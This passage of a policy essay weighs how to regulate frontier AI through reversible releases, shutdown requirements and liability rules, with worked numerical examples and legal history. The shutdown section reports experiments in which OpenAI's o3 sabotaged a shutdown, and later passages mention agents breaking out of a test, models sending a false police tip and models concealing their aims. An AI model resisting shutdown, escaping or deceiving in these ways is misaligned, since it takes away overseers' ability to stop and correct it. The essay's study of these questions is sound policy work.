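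All these comparisons assume that the government learns during the delay whether the technology is harmful. If it would detect a harmful technology only half the time, waiting beats final release only when *p* is above 4%. If it learns nothing, it has wasted 2. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Many flaws in a new technology appear only when people use it, and in that case the government learns more from a small release that it can withdraw than from waiting.

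### When caution is irreversible too

Sunstein bases an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on the economists' result. Under it, regulators who do not know the size, timing or likelihood of an irreversible loss should spend money, or take a precaution such as a delay, to keep the ability to prevent it. The judge Richard Posner uses this reasoning to defend early cuts in greenhouse gases as a way of buying an option to slow global warming later at a lower cost.

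But caution can also cause permanent harm. Sunstein observes that a country which burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible dangers too. A death while officials study a medicine is as permanent as a death the medicine causes. In the example, such harms increase the loss from waiting. If that loss is 8 instead of 2, waiting is better than final release only when *p* is above 8%.

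*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) also accounts for the money that regulation makes companies spend. A company that installs a filter at a power station cannot get its money back if the pollution proves harmless, so a government that regulates today gives up the option of waiting to see whether it needs to. In Pindyck's simplest model, the damage from each unit of pollution changes at random, and the government can at any time pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost to end emissions. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government would act once the expected damage exceeds that cost. Pindyck shows that it should wait until the expected damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ falls as the damage becomes more volatile.

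If the interest rate is 4% and damage has no trend but typically changes by 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice the usual threshold. If the typical change is 40%, it should wait until the damage is about 3.7 times the threshold. Greater uncertainty therefore justifies a longer delay before regulating, whereas for Arrow and Fisher it justified a longer delay before felling the forest. Pindyck also cites the economist Charles Kolstad, who found that uncertainty could push policy in either direction once part of the cost of regulation could not be recovered.

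Pindyck's model assumes that the damage changes gradually and that a government that waits can still act. Both assumptions may be false if an AI system escapes human control, so the argument for postponing regulation is much weaker in that case. The argument is more useful for choosing between regulations. Legislators can repeal a record-keeping duty next year at little cost, but they cannot undo the delay to medicines that a ten-year ban has caused. Someone who takes irreversibility seriously should prefer rules that are themselves reversible, such as those that expire unless renewed.

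### Modified organisms in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) on genetically modified organisms notes that living organisms may multiply and cross borders, with effects that may be irreversible. It therefore tries to keep decisions open by requiring developers to proceed step by step. They may loosen containment and enlarge a release only if the results of earlier steps support the next one. Before they sell an organism, they must complete satisfactory field tests in ecosystems it could affect.

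A developer needs written consent for each release. The authority has 90 days to respond, not counting time spent waiting for information it requested, and its silence does not count as permission. Requiring explicit consent avoids the weakness in American drug law that nearly let thalidomide onto the market.

Consent to sell lasts at most ten years. To renew it, the company must apply at least nine months before it expires and report its monitoring results. The authorities may then change any of the conditions. But the company can keep selling on the old terms until they decide, so if they are slow, the consent continues past its expiry date.

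Monitoring must cover delayed and unforeseen effects. Governments keep registers of where farmers grow modified crops so that inspectors can find them. A company that learns of a new danger must act immediately and tell the authorities, who can amend or end the consent. A single country can also ban the product provisionally, but only on detailed grounds based on new evidence or a new analysis. The company therefore bears the burden of proof before consent, and the authorities bear most of it afterwards.

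These powers end permission to sell an organism, which is easier than removing the organism itself. Developers must submit emergency plans before a field trial, but the Directive states only that "means should be sought" to make it easier to retrieve an organism in an emergency.

In the early 2000s the American company Scotts tested a creeping bentgrass, a type of lawn grass, that resisted a common weedkiller. Government researchers found that its pollen had fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away, and the grass established itself outside the test fields in Oregon. The US Department of Agriculture fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007. Ten years later the department lifted its restrictions on the grass, which was still growing wild. For a plant like this, the first outdoor trial is the irreversible step, so a regulator needs to assess whether the release can be undone before that trial rather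 than when the company applies to sell the plant.

European caution has also meant lost harvests. For most of the period since 2001, European farmers have grown only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. In 2016 the US National Academies found no sound evidence that modified crops were riskier to eat than others, though they described weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkillers as a major agricultural problem. Some of the lost harvests are due to political opposition rather than the Directive.

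In June 2026 the EU relaxed the rules for plants whose genes breeders have edited without adding material from species that could not cross with them. According to the European Commission, the change applies from July 2028. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
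|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could arise naturally or through conventional breeding | All others, including any edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide |
| Before release | A declaration that the plant qualifies | Consent based on a risk assessment |
| Monitoring | None under the rules for modified organisms | Required, unless the authority has good reason to waive it |
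| Expiry | None | None after the first renewal, unless the authorities decide otherwise |

Part of the reason is that no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventionally bred one with the same DNA sequence, so inspectors could not find the edited plants for a recall by testing. They would have to rely on the seed labels and public database that the regulation requires.

The change also partly fits the theory of option value. Keeping an option open is worth less as uncertainty shrinks, and the EU cites existing scientific evidence on the safety of such plants. But removing the expiry date from a consent shifts the burden of justification from the company, which would have to give reasons for continuing, to the authorities, who would have to find reasons to stop. That shift is easier to defend for a plant that could have come from ordinary breeding than for modified microbes,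 which may spread much more easily. Applied Microbiology International describes a proposal that would make consents unlimited for modified microbes too.

### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI developer decides how far a release can be undone when it chooses how to supply the model. It can host the model on computers it controls and let people send requests over the internet. Or it can publish the weights, the trained parameters that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes what follows from each choice:

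| After release | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a flaw | The developer changes the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
| Stopping a dangerous user | The developer closes the account, if it notices | The developer has no means of doing so |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can delete only its own copy |
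| Studying its inner workings | Only people whom the developer admits | Anyone |

Anthropic was able to shut off two models for every user in June 2026 because it hosted them. If it had published the weights, a government order could have stopped further downloads but not recovered the copies people had already downloaded. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that people cannot remove by retraining a downloaded model, but Ramakrishnan reports that they have not succeeded and may never succeed.

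In the worked example, a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not an open-weight one. Withdrawing a model may not undo its effects, because someone who has already obtained instructions for making a pathogen keeps them after the developer closes the account. If thieves copy a hosted model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A rule that relies on withdrawal therefore also needs strong protection against theft and quick detection of misuse.

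Publishing weights has large benefits, some of them for safety. Independent researchers can examine how a model works in ways they generally can't through a company's website, and smaller firms become less dependent on a few large ones. An open release adds little danger if equally capable weights are already public. The first release at a new level of dangerous ability deserves the most scrutiny, because that ability can no longer be kept under control afterward.

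A developer could host such a model for a year and publish the weights if the record was good. The record would be incomplete because users of a hosted model cannot freely alter it, and people often discover how to get more out of a model only after its release. Testers could fill in some of the record by removing the safeguards themselves and measuring what the altered model can do. Ramakrishnan also describes an arrangement in which trusted researchers receive the weights and everyone else uses the hosted version. This preserves much of the research value of publishing the weights, but each additional copy adds to the risk of theft.

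### Shutdown requirements

A shutdown requirement obliges a developer or user to be able to stop a running AI system. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. SB 1047, a California bill that Tokson supported and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their largest models. This would have covered only copies that the developer controlled, not copies that others had downloaded.

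An inspector can test this kind of rule with a drill, without a theory of how the model might go wrong. If a company commits to stopping every copy of a model within 15 minutes, the inspector can choose a day, give the order and time the shutdown. The drill might reveal that one data centre never received the command, or that the only employee with the password was on holiday.

The drill does not show what would happen if the model resisted. In experiments that the research group Palisade published in 2025, AI models worked through mathematics problems and received a warning that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Such sabotage makes the switch fail whatever the cause, though training that rewards finishing tasks may explain it better than a wish to survive.

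Microsoft has tried to address the problem by setting rules for how its models behave. Its draft code, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This ranking targets the kind of behaviour Palisade observed. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development only from 2027.

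Even after such training, nobody could be sure that a model would obey in a situation its developers had not tested. A shutdown switch is safer if it works without the model's cooperation. Staff could cut the power or cancel the passwords that give the model access to other computers, provided that the model could not alter those controls. This works only on machines the staff can reach. If the model has copied itself to other machines, their owners have to find it first.

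### Dependence on AI systems

A working off-switch may still be too harmful to use. A hospital might begin by letting an AI system suggest staff rotas, and could drop it the next morning. Five years later, the system may also order medicines and assign beds, and the people who used to do that work may have left, so switching it off would endanger patients.

In the worked example, withdrawing a harmful technology costs 5, so a release that can be withdrawn is better than waiting as long as *p* is below 40%. More generally, this limit is 2/*x*, where *x* is the cost of withdrawal. If people come to depend on the technology and *x* rises to 50, the limit falls to 4%, close to the 2% limit for a release that cannot be withdrawn. A decision that was easy to reverse at first can therefore become almost irreversible even if the product stays the same.

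Dependence also raises the amount of evidence officials need before they act. If leaving a harmful system on would do 100 units of damage and switching it off would do 5, they should switch it off once they think it is more than 5% likely to be harmful. If switching it off would do 60 units of damage, they should wait until the probability exceeds 60%, and by then it may be too late. Congress faced a mild version of this problem over saccharin, which diabetics could not replace.

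In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed how much disruption a sudden stop can cause. It disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. SB 1047 addressed this danger by directing developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. That is sensible in an emergency, but it doesn't limit how much disruption a shutdown would cause.

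A licence for a new model cannot easily control how much organisations come to depend on it, because no one decides the total. Each hospital or bank judges only whether the model helps its own work. Regulators would have to set conditions for the users instead. EU financial law already does this for outside computer services. Since January 2025, banks have needed a plan for leaving any provider that supports a critical function. A similar rule for AI could require power companies and hospitals to show that they can run essential services without a particular model.

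Switching to a competitor's model would satisfy such a rule if only one model failed, but not if the same flaw affected all of them or a government had to stop every model above some level of ability. In those cases, an organisation would need simpler software or people who can still do the work by hand. Keeping them uses up part of the savings that made the AI system attractive, which is the cost of being able to switch it off. The staff also need practice. If a hospital worked without its AI system for one day each month, it would find out what it could no longer do while it could still turn the system back on.

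## Strict liability for harm

Withdrawing a dangerous model does not help the people it has already hurt, but a court can order the company responsible to compensate them. The prospect of paying also gives the company a reason to prevent the harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to take that care.

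Liability has support in the Trump administration. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. American courts have few precedents on how careful an AI developer must be, or on whether the developer or the user pays for harm caused by an AI agent.

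### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Nearby tugs could have pumped it out, but the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner was partly to blame. Under his formula, an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. American judges usually tell juries only that people must act with reasonable care, but Hand's formula is the best-known account of what reasonable care means.

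Suppose an AI developer decides against a monitoring system that costs $40 million, and its model then causes $10 billion of damage. Lowering the chance of that damage by one percentage point would have been worth $100 million, so the developer was negligent if the system would have lowered it by more than 0.4 of a point, and otherwise owes nothing. For a harm like loss of control, nobody could defend an estimate that the reduction was above or below that threshold.

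Hand knew his formula was hard to apply. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) he wrote that statistics could in theory supply the probability of harm, but were never available. Jurors can manage without them in a case about a barge or a car because they have some idea of what careful people do, but they have no experience of training a frontier model that would give them a similar idea.

Under strict liability, the court needs to establish only what happened and what caused it. The developer decides beforehand whether the monitoring system is worth $40 million by comparing the price with the damages it expects to pay. The developer has no better statistics than the court, but it knows the model better, and if it underestimates the risk, it pays for the mistake as long as it has the money. But the incentive depends on how likely the developer thinks an accident is. A developer that sincerely puts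 the chance at one in a million expects to pay $10,000 in damages and will not buy the system.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees a further problem with negligence, which requires a claimant to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. If no known precaution reliably stops a capable model from pursuing the wrong goals, a developer may take every reasonable step and still not be liable for a disaster it causes.

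### How many models to release

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the choice of liability rule also affects how much of a dangerous activity people undertake. Suppose a developer could release up to four models in a year. Even with every reasonable precaution, each release causes others $5 million in expected harm and earns less than the one before.

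| Release | Profit before damages | Expected harm | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Second | $7 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Third | $4 million | $5 million | −$1 million |
| Fourth | $1 million | $5 million | −$4 million |

Under negligence, a careful developer pays for none of the harm, so it releases all four models. It earns $22 million and other people lose $20 million, a net gain of $2 million. Under strict liability, it releases only the first two. It earns $17 million before damages and causes $10 million of harm, a net gain of $7 million.

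A court applying negligence could ask whether the third release was reasonable. Courts rarely do this, because they would have to know what the activity was worth to the person doing it. For example, they ask how carefully a motorist drove, but not whether the trip was worth making.

A corresponding weakness of strict liability is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid danger. This matters much less for an engineered pandemic, which victims could hardly avoid, than for road accidents, where pedestrians can choose where to cross.

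### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

In 1860 water from a new reservoir at John Rylands's cotton mill in Lancashire broke through old mine shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had left the work to an engineer and a contractor, and did not know about the shafts. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable anyway. Colin Blackburn, a judge in the court below, had reasoned that someone who keeps a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". The Lords limited this rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which excluded ordinary uses such as household plumbing.

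American judges developed a similar rule for activities such as blasting and storing explosives. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has defined these activities three times in its Restatements, which summarize the common law and which courts often follow.

| Restatement | When strict liability applies |
|---|---|
| First (1938) | The activity is uncommon and carries a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care cannot eliminate |
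| Second (1977) | The court weighs six factors: the degree of risk, the size of the likely harm, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and its value to the community |
| Third (2010) | The activity is uncommon and carries a foreseeable, highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care |

Courts have applied these tests narrowly. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, near Chicago. The railway that had to pay for the clean-up argued that the manufacturer who shipped the chemical was strictly liable. Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court in 1990, rejected that argument. He reasoned that acrylonitrile does not leak from a tank car unless somebody has been careless, so negligence law could deal with the danger.

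The same reasoning would exclude some AI harms from strict liability. If thieves copy a model's weights from an unprotected computer, ordinary care by the developer would probably have prevented the theft. Loss of control fits the Restatements better, because nobody has shown that any amount of care would eliminate the danger.

The Third Restatement's phrase "highly significant risk" partly reintroduces the need to estimate probability. The Restatement explains that a risk can qualify because harm is likely, or because the harm would be enormous even though it is fairly unlikely. A judge must still decide how unlikely is too unlikely, but only roughly and once for the whole activity, whereas under the Hand formula a court needs a figure for each precaution the developer omitted.

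Whether frontier AI is "uncommon" depends on which activity the court looks at. Very few companies train frontier models, but many people use them. The Third Restatement considers electricity supply to be in common usage, even though a single company may run it, because its wires reach nearly every building. A developer could plausibly make the same argument about a chatbot. The argument would be harder to make about an experimental model that only the developer's own staff can use.

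The law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Without strict liability, victims would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and standards for all four are still being developed. Calo still expects negligence law to improve companies' practices, as it has in computer security.

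### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature can make an activity subject to strict liability without waiting for a court to apply the Restatements. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill for American states to adopt. The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model are abnormally dangerous activities. A developer would pay for all the catastrophic harm its model caused, and could not plead that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

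Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

A court can count deaths without estimating any probability, but the thresholds produce some odd results. If a model kills 99 people, their families have to rely on ordinary law, but one more death would make the developer strictly liable to all 100 families. Deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over any 12 months count toward the threshold, even if they come from separate events, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could reach it through scattered errors in medical advice. The bill has no provision for subtracting the lives that the same advice saved.

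The bill covers a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Nobody has to judge that capability in advance, because it is evident once a model has caused 100 deaths. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, applies the computing threshold to the model, but the bill itself applies it to the developer. A company that had passed the threshold once would therefore also be liable for capable models trained with less computation, while a company that had never passed it would be exempt even if it built an equally dangerous model.

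Liability is "joint and several", meaning that victims can collect the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. Suppose one developer trains a model, another retrains it, and the retrained model causes $2 billion of damage. The victims can claim the full $2 billion from the first developer. If a court attributes 30% of the harm to the second developer, the first can recover $600 million from it. Victims don't have to argue about each developer's share, and the other developers bear the risk that one cannot pay.

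The bill exempts companies that only use or resell a model, as well as cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, although other laws still apply to them. The institute objects that developers use contracts to shift liability onto small firms with little ability to test or fix a model. The bill would make such contracts unenforceable.

A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years, including those caused by altered versions. An attack in February 2032 using weights published in January 2027 would fall outside this clause, although copies of the weights would still exist. The clause for other models has neither the time limit nor the foreseeability requirement. If courts read the open-weight clause as limiting liability, a developer would face less liability for a model that nobody can recall than for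 one it can switch off. The foreseeability requirement would also let the developer argue about what it could have predicted, an argument that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

For other harms, a companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply product liability. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Distributors and businesses that deploy the model could share the liability.

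### Bills in Congress

On 7 October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House from Massachusetts, published a draft bill for discussion called the CLAIM Act, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers who had taken reasonable care would still be liable for harm caused by their agents, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

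The draft responds to a gap in laws written for people. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. Stanciuc reports that Weil warns existing law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a different standard for hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that developers and operators of agents could face criminal as well as civil liability. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. A court would therefore have to decide which limits were reasonable, and would face much the same difficulty as under the Hand formula. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would make developers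 liable for defective design and for failing to warn of dangers, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU rewrote its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new rules treat software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product, and they apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court in the United States has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

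Under the directive, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The person does have to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people may expect or that the law requires, and that the defect caused the injury. Because outsiders can rarely see inside an AI system, courts must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it to
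- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the injury

If a defect typically causes a certain kind of injury, the court must also presume that it caused the claimant's injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. For example, if an AI system tells a diabetic to take ten times the right dose of insulin, the patient can point to the obvious malfunction, and the company has to produce evidence that something else caused the injury.

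The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance or on its industry's usual practice. The defence could still matter a great deal for frontier AI. Researchers have published many warnings that a model might conceal its aims, but a developer could argue that no existing method would have shown that its particular model was doing so. The defence is stronger when less can be found out about a model, whereas under pure strict liability the developer would pay regardless.

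A developer that hosts a model has a weaker defence than one that sells a finished product, because the relevant knowledge includes anything that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product. National governments may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it in the public interest. Under the previous directive, Finland and Luxembourg had removed it altogether.

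Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a power company could not use it to recover the cost of a cyberattack. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. The directive covers products that have reached the market or come into use, so it probably would not cover an accident with a model that its developer has neither sold nor put into service for anyone.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who cannot use the product rules therefore depend on national negligence law.

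### Benefits that developers do not collect

Ramakrishnan defends negligence by first pointing out that AI models benefit many people who never pay the developer. Suppose each of the four releases in the example also brings outsiders $4 million in benefits, perhaps because other firms learn from it. The third release is now worth a net $3 million to society, and the fourth breaks even. Under strict liability the developer still stops after two, because it pays for the harm to outsiders but does not collect their benefits. The year's net gain to society is $15 million under strict liability and $18 million under negligence.

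Ramakrishnan also describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. Under a completely general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would blame the original developer unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. The maker of a narrow system can anticipate most misuses, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can't foresee them all or easily insure against them.

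A supporter of strict liability can answer the first example without giving up the rule. American law already limits strict liability to the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. A haulier carrying dynamite is strictly liable if the dynamite explodes, but not if the lorry runs over a pedestrian. Similarly, a developer could be strictly liable for a pandemic or an escaped model, but liable for an ordinary theft only if it was negligent. The Future of Life Institute's bill bases its limit on the amount of harm, which serves a similar purpose less precisely. Weil's proposal is also selective, and Ramakrishnan notes that it might apply a stricter standard to general-purpose models than to narrow ones.

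Governments could also reward benefits to others through research grants or prizes, and hold developers liable for the full cost of the harm. This is the usual economic answer, but governments would have to measure benefits that are about as uncertain as the harms.

Neither reply fully answers the objection when the same ability can prevent a catastrophe or cause one. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. If the developer has to pay for a catastrophic attack but earns little from the attacks that defenders prevent, it may withhold the model from both groups. The outcome then depends largely on whether the developer can supply defenders separately, as developers already try to do by giving selected organisations early access.

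Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law, because it usually provides no compensation for purely financial or emotional harm. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, the customer may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan would have courts impose a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

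A second change would help victims who cannot see how a developer built its model. If the model had clearly malfunctioned, a jury could infer carelessness from that alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful. That would bring negligence close to strict liability in practice, since few developers could prove they had taken enough care with a model nobody fully understands. But it would still protect a developer whose model worked as intended and was used by a criminal.

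Negligence also covers some harms that product liability misses. A developer can be careless in guarding a model's weights, or in running a model inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026. The institute's bill applies to development and training as well as release, so it appears to cover both situations, but only when the result is catastrophic.

### Proving what caused the harm

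Future of Life Institute staff argue that victims cannot be expected to prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness and also makes causation easier to prove. A negligence claimant must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, while a strict liability claimant need only show that the model caused it.

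Even under strict liability, causation can be hard to prove. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes a widespread view among scholars that opaque and unpredictable AI systems disrupt ordinary ideas of causation and make existing liability law inadequate. Misuse makes causation even harder to prove, because a criminal who used a model might have caused the same harm without it.

Suppose a country suffers 100 serious cyberattacks a year before a model's release and 130 afterwards, and that the model accounts for the whole increase. Nobody can tell which attackers needed the model. The chance that the model caused any particular attack is 30 in 130, or 23%. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not, so every victim loses and the developer pays nothing for the 30 extra attacks. If attacks instead rise to 210, the chance is 110 in 210,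 or 52%, so every victim can win and the developer pays for all 210, although the model caused only 110.

Courts could instead award each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability of causation, which in the first case would be 23%. Over all 130 attacks, the developer would then pay for the equivalent of 30. American courts have done something similar when patients could no longer identify a drug's manufacturer, dividing the damages by market share. To do this for AI, courts would need good figures for attacks with and without it, and no such figures exist for loss of control. But if an AI system escaped and did damage by its own actions, victims would mainly have to trace the damage to a particular model, rather than establish what a human attacker might have done without it.

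Developers may also deny that they could have foreseen the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the exact path from its model to the injury was new or obscure. LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned in a statement to US senators that existing law will also do too little to deter malicious misuse by users. The institute's bill only partly solves this problem. It excludes developers whose contribution was too remote from the harm, so courts would still have to decide when a terrorist's choice made the developer's contribution too remote.

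### Whether developers would look for dangers

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection applies to every form of liability. Society depends on AI developers to discover the dangers of their models, but the threat of lawsuits discourages them from looking for those dangers or telling anyone what they find. In 1935, as asbestos companies began to face claims from sick workers, Sumner Simpson, the head of one company, wrote to another company's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".

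A developer's incentive to investigate depends on the liability rule. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that would do $50 million of damage. A study that would find the flaw costs $1 million, and repairing it costs $10 million, so investigating and making any needed repair costs $6 million on average. Under strict liability, a developer that stays ignorant expects to pay $25 million, so it investigates. Under negligence, it may pay nothing if it did not know of the flaw and a court does not blame it for failing to look. Courts can reduce this advantage of ignorance by treating inadequate testing as negligence, but then they have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

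The advantage of strict liability disappears if victims rarely discover what hurt them. If they could trace the damage to the model only one time in ten, a developer that didn't look for the flaw would pay $2.5 million on average, less than the $6 million cost of finding and repairing it. Publishing the study would make tracing easier, so a developer under strict liability may want to learn about a danger but keep it secret.

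Governments can require disclosure separately from liability. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. Companies can comply with such an order only for incidents they have noticed, so they cannot report dangers they never looked for.

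Aviation law offers a way to reduce the conflict between learning from accidents and compensating victims. Under US law, lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a suit for damages, though they may use its factual findings. A similar rule could let AI developers share their analysis of an incident with an investigator without giving claimants an admission of fault to use in court. Under the EU's product rules, if a company withholds relevant evidence from a court, the court presumes its product was defective. This gives companies a reason to disclose evidence once a case has begun, but not to create it beforehand.

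Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating the dangers properly. These evaluators would not have to pay damages for what they found, and they could insist on tests that a developer would rather not run.

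## Harms larger than anyone can pay for

A court can order a developer to pay for a catastrophe, but the developer can pay only what it owns. A company that cannot pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and the threat of those damages gives it too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by half a percentage point. It prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion. The precaution saves the developer half a percent of that, or $0.25 billion in expected damages, so the developer won't buy it even under strict liability. The developer would have to be worth at least $200 billion before the purchase made financial sense.

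The leading developers are valued at more than that, but much of their value is the future profit that investors expect, which would disappear after such a disaster. A large company can also train a model in a subsidiary with few assets, which leaves victims less to claim.

The problem also affects which products a company chooses. Voeneky and Schmidt (2022), in *Fostering the Common Good*, model a company choosing between two AI products, either of which would bankrupt it if things went badly. The company picks the product that earns more if things go well, even if that product could do far more harm.

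Ramakrishnan counts this against strict liability. Under negligence, reasonable care can save a developer from bankruptcy. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion of assets might cause $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns follow from his figures:

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus damages the developer expects to pay | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
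|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic measures, which cost it least overall. Under negligence it would choose the advanced measures if a court would accept them as reasonable care, because it could then spend $50 million and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive measures too, but on these figures it would not, because they cost $200 million and freedom from liability is worth at most $100 million to this developer. If a court insisted on the comprehensive measures, the developer would choose the basic ones again.

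### The Price-Anderson Act

The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst accident a reactor might have. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees victims some money and caps what the industry owes. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current limits for large reactors:

| Source of money | Who pays | Limit for one accident |
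|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Premiums charged after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | A further 5%, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything more | Nobody, unless Congress acts | None set |

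Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full premiums would take more than six years. If damages exceed the cap, the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* commits Congress to do whatever it finds necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly. It does not specify a source for the money, though Congress may charge the industry more.

In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Victims then have to prove only that they suffered harm and that the accident caused it, much as under strict liability (Henson, 2024, *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*).

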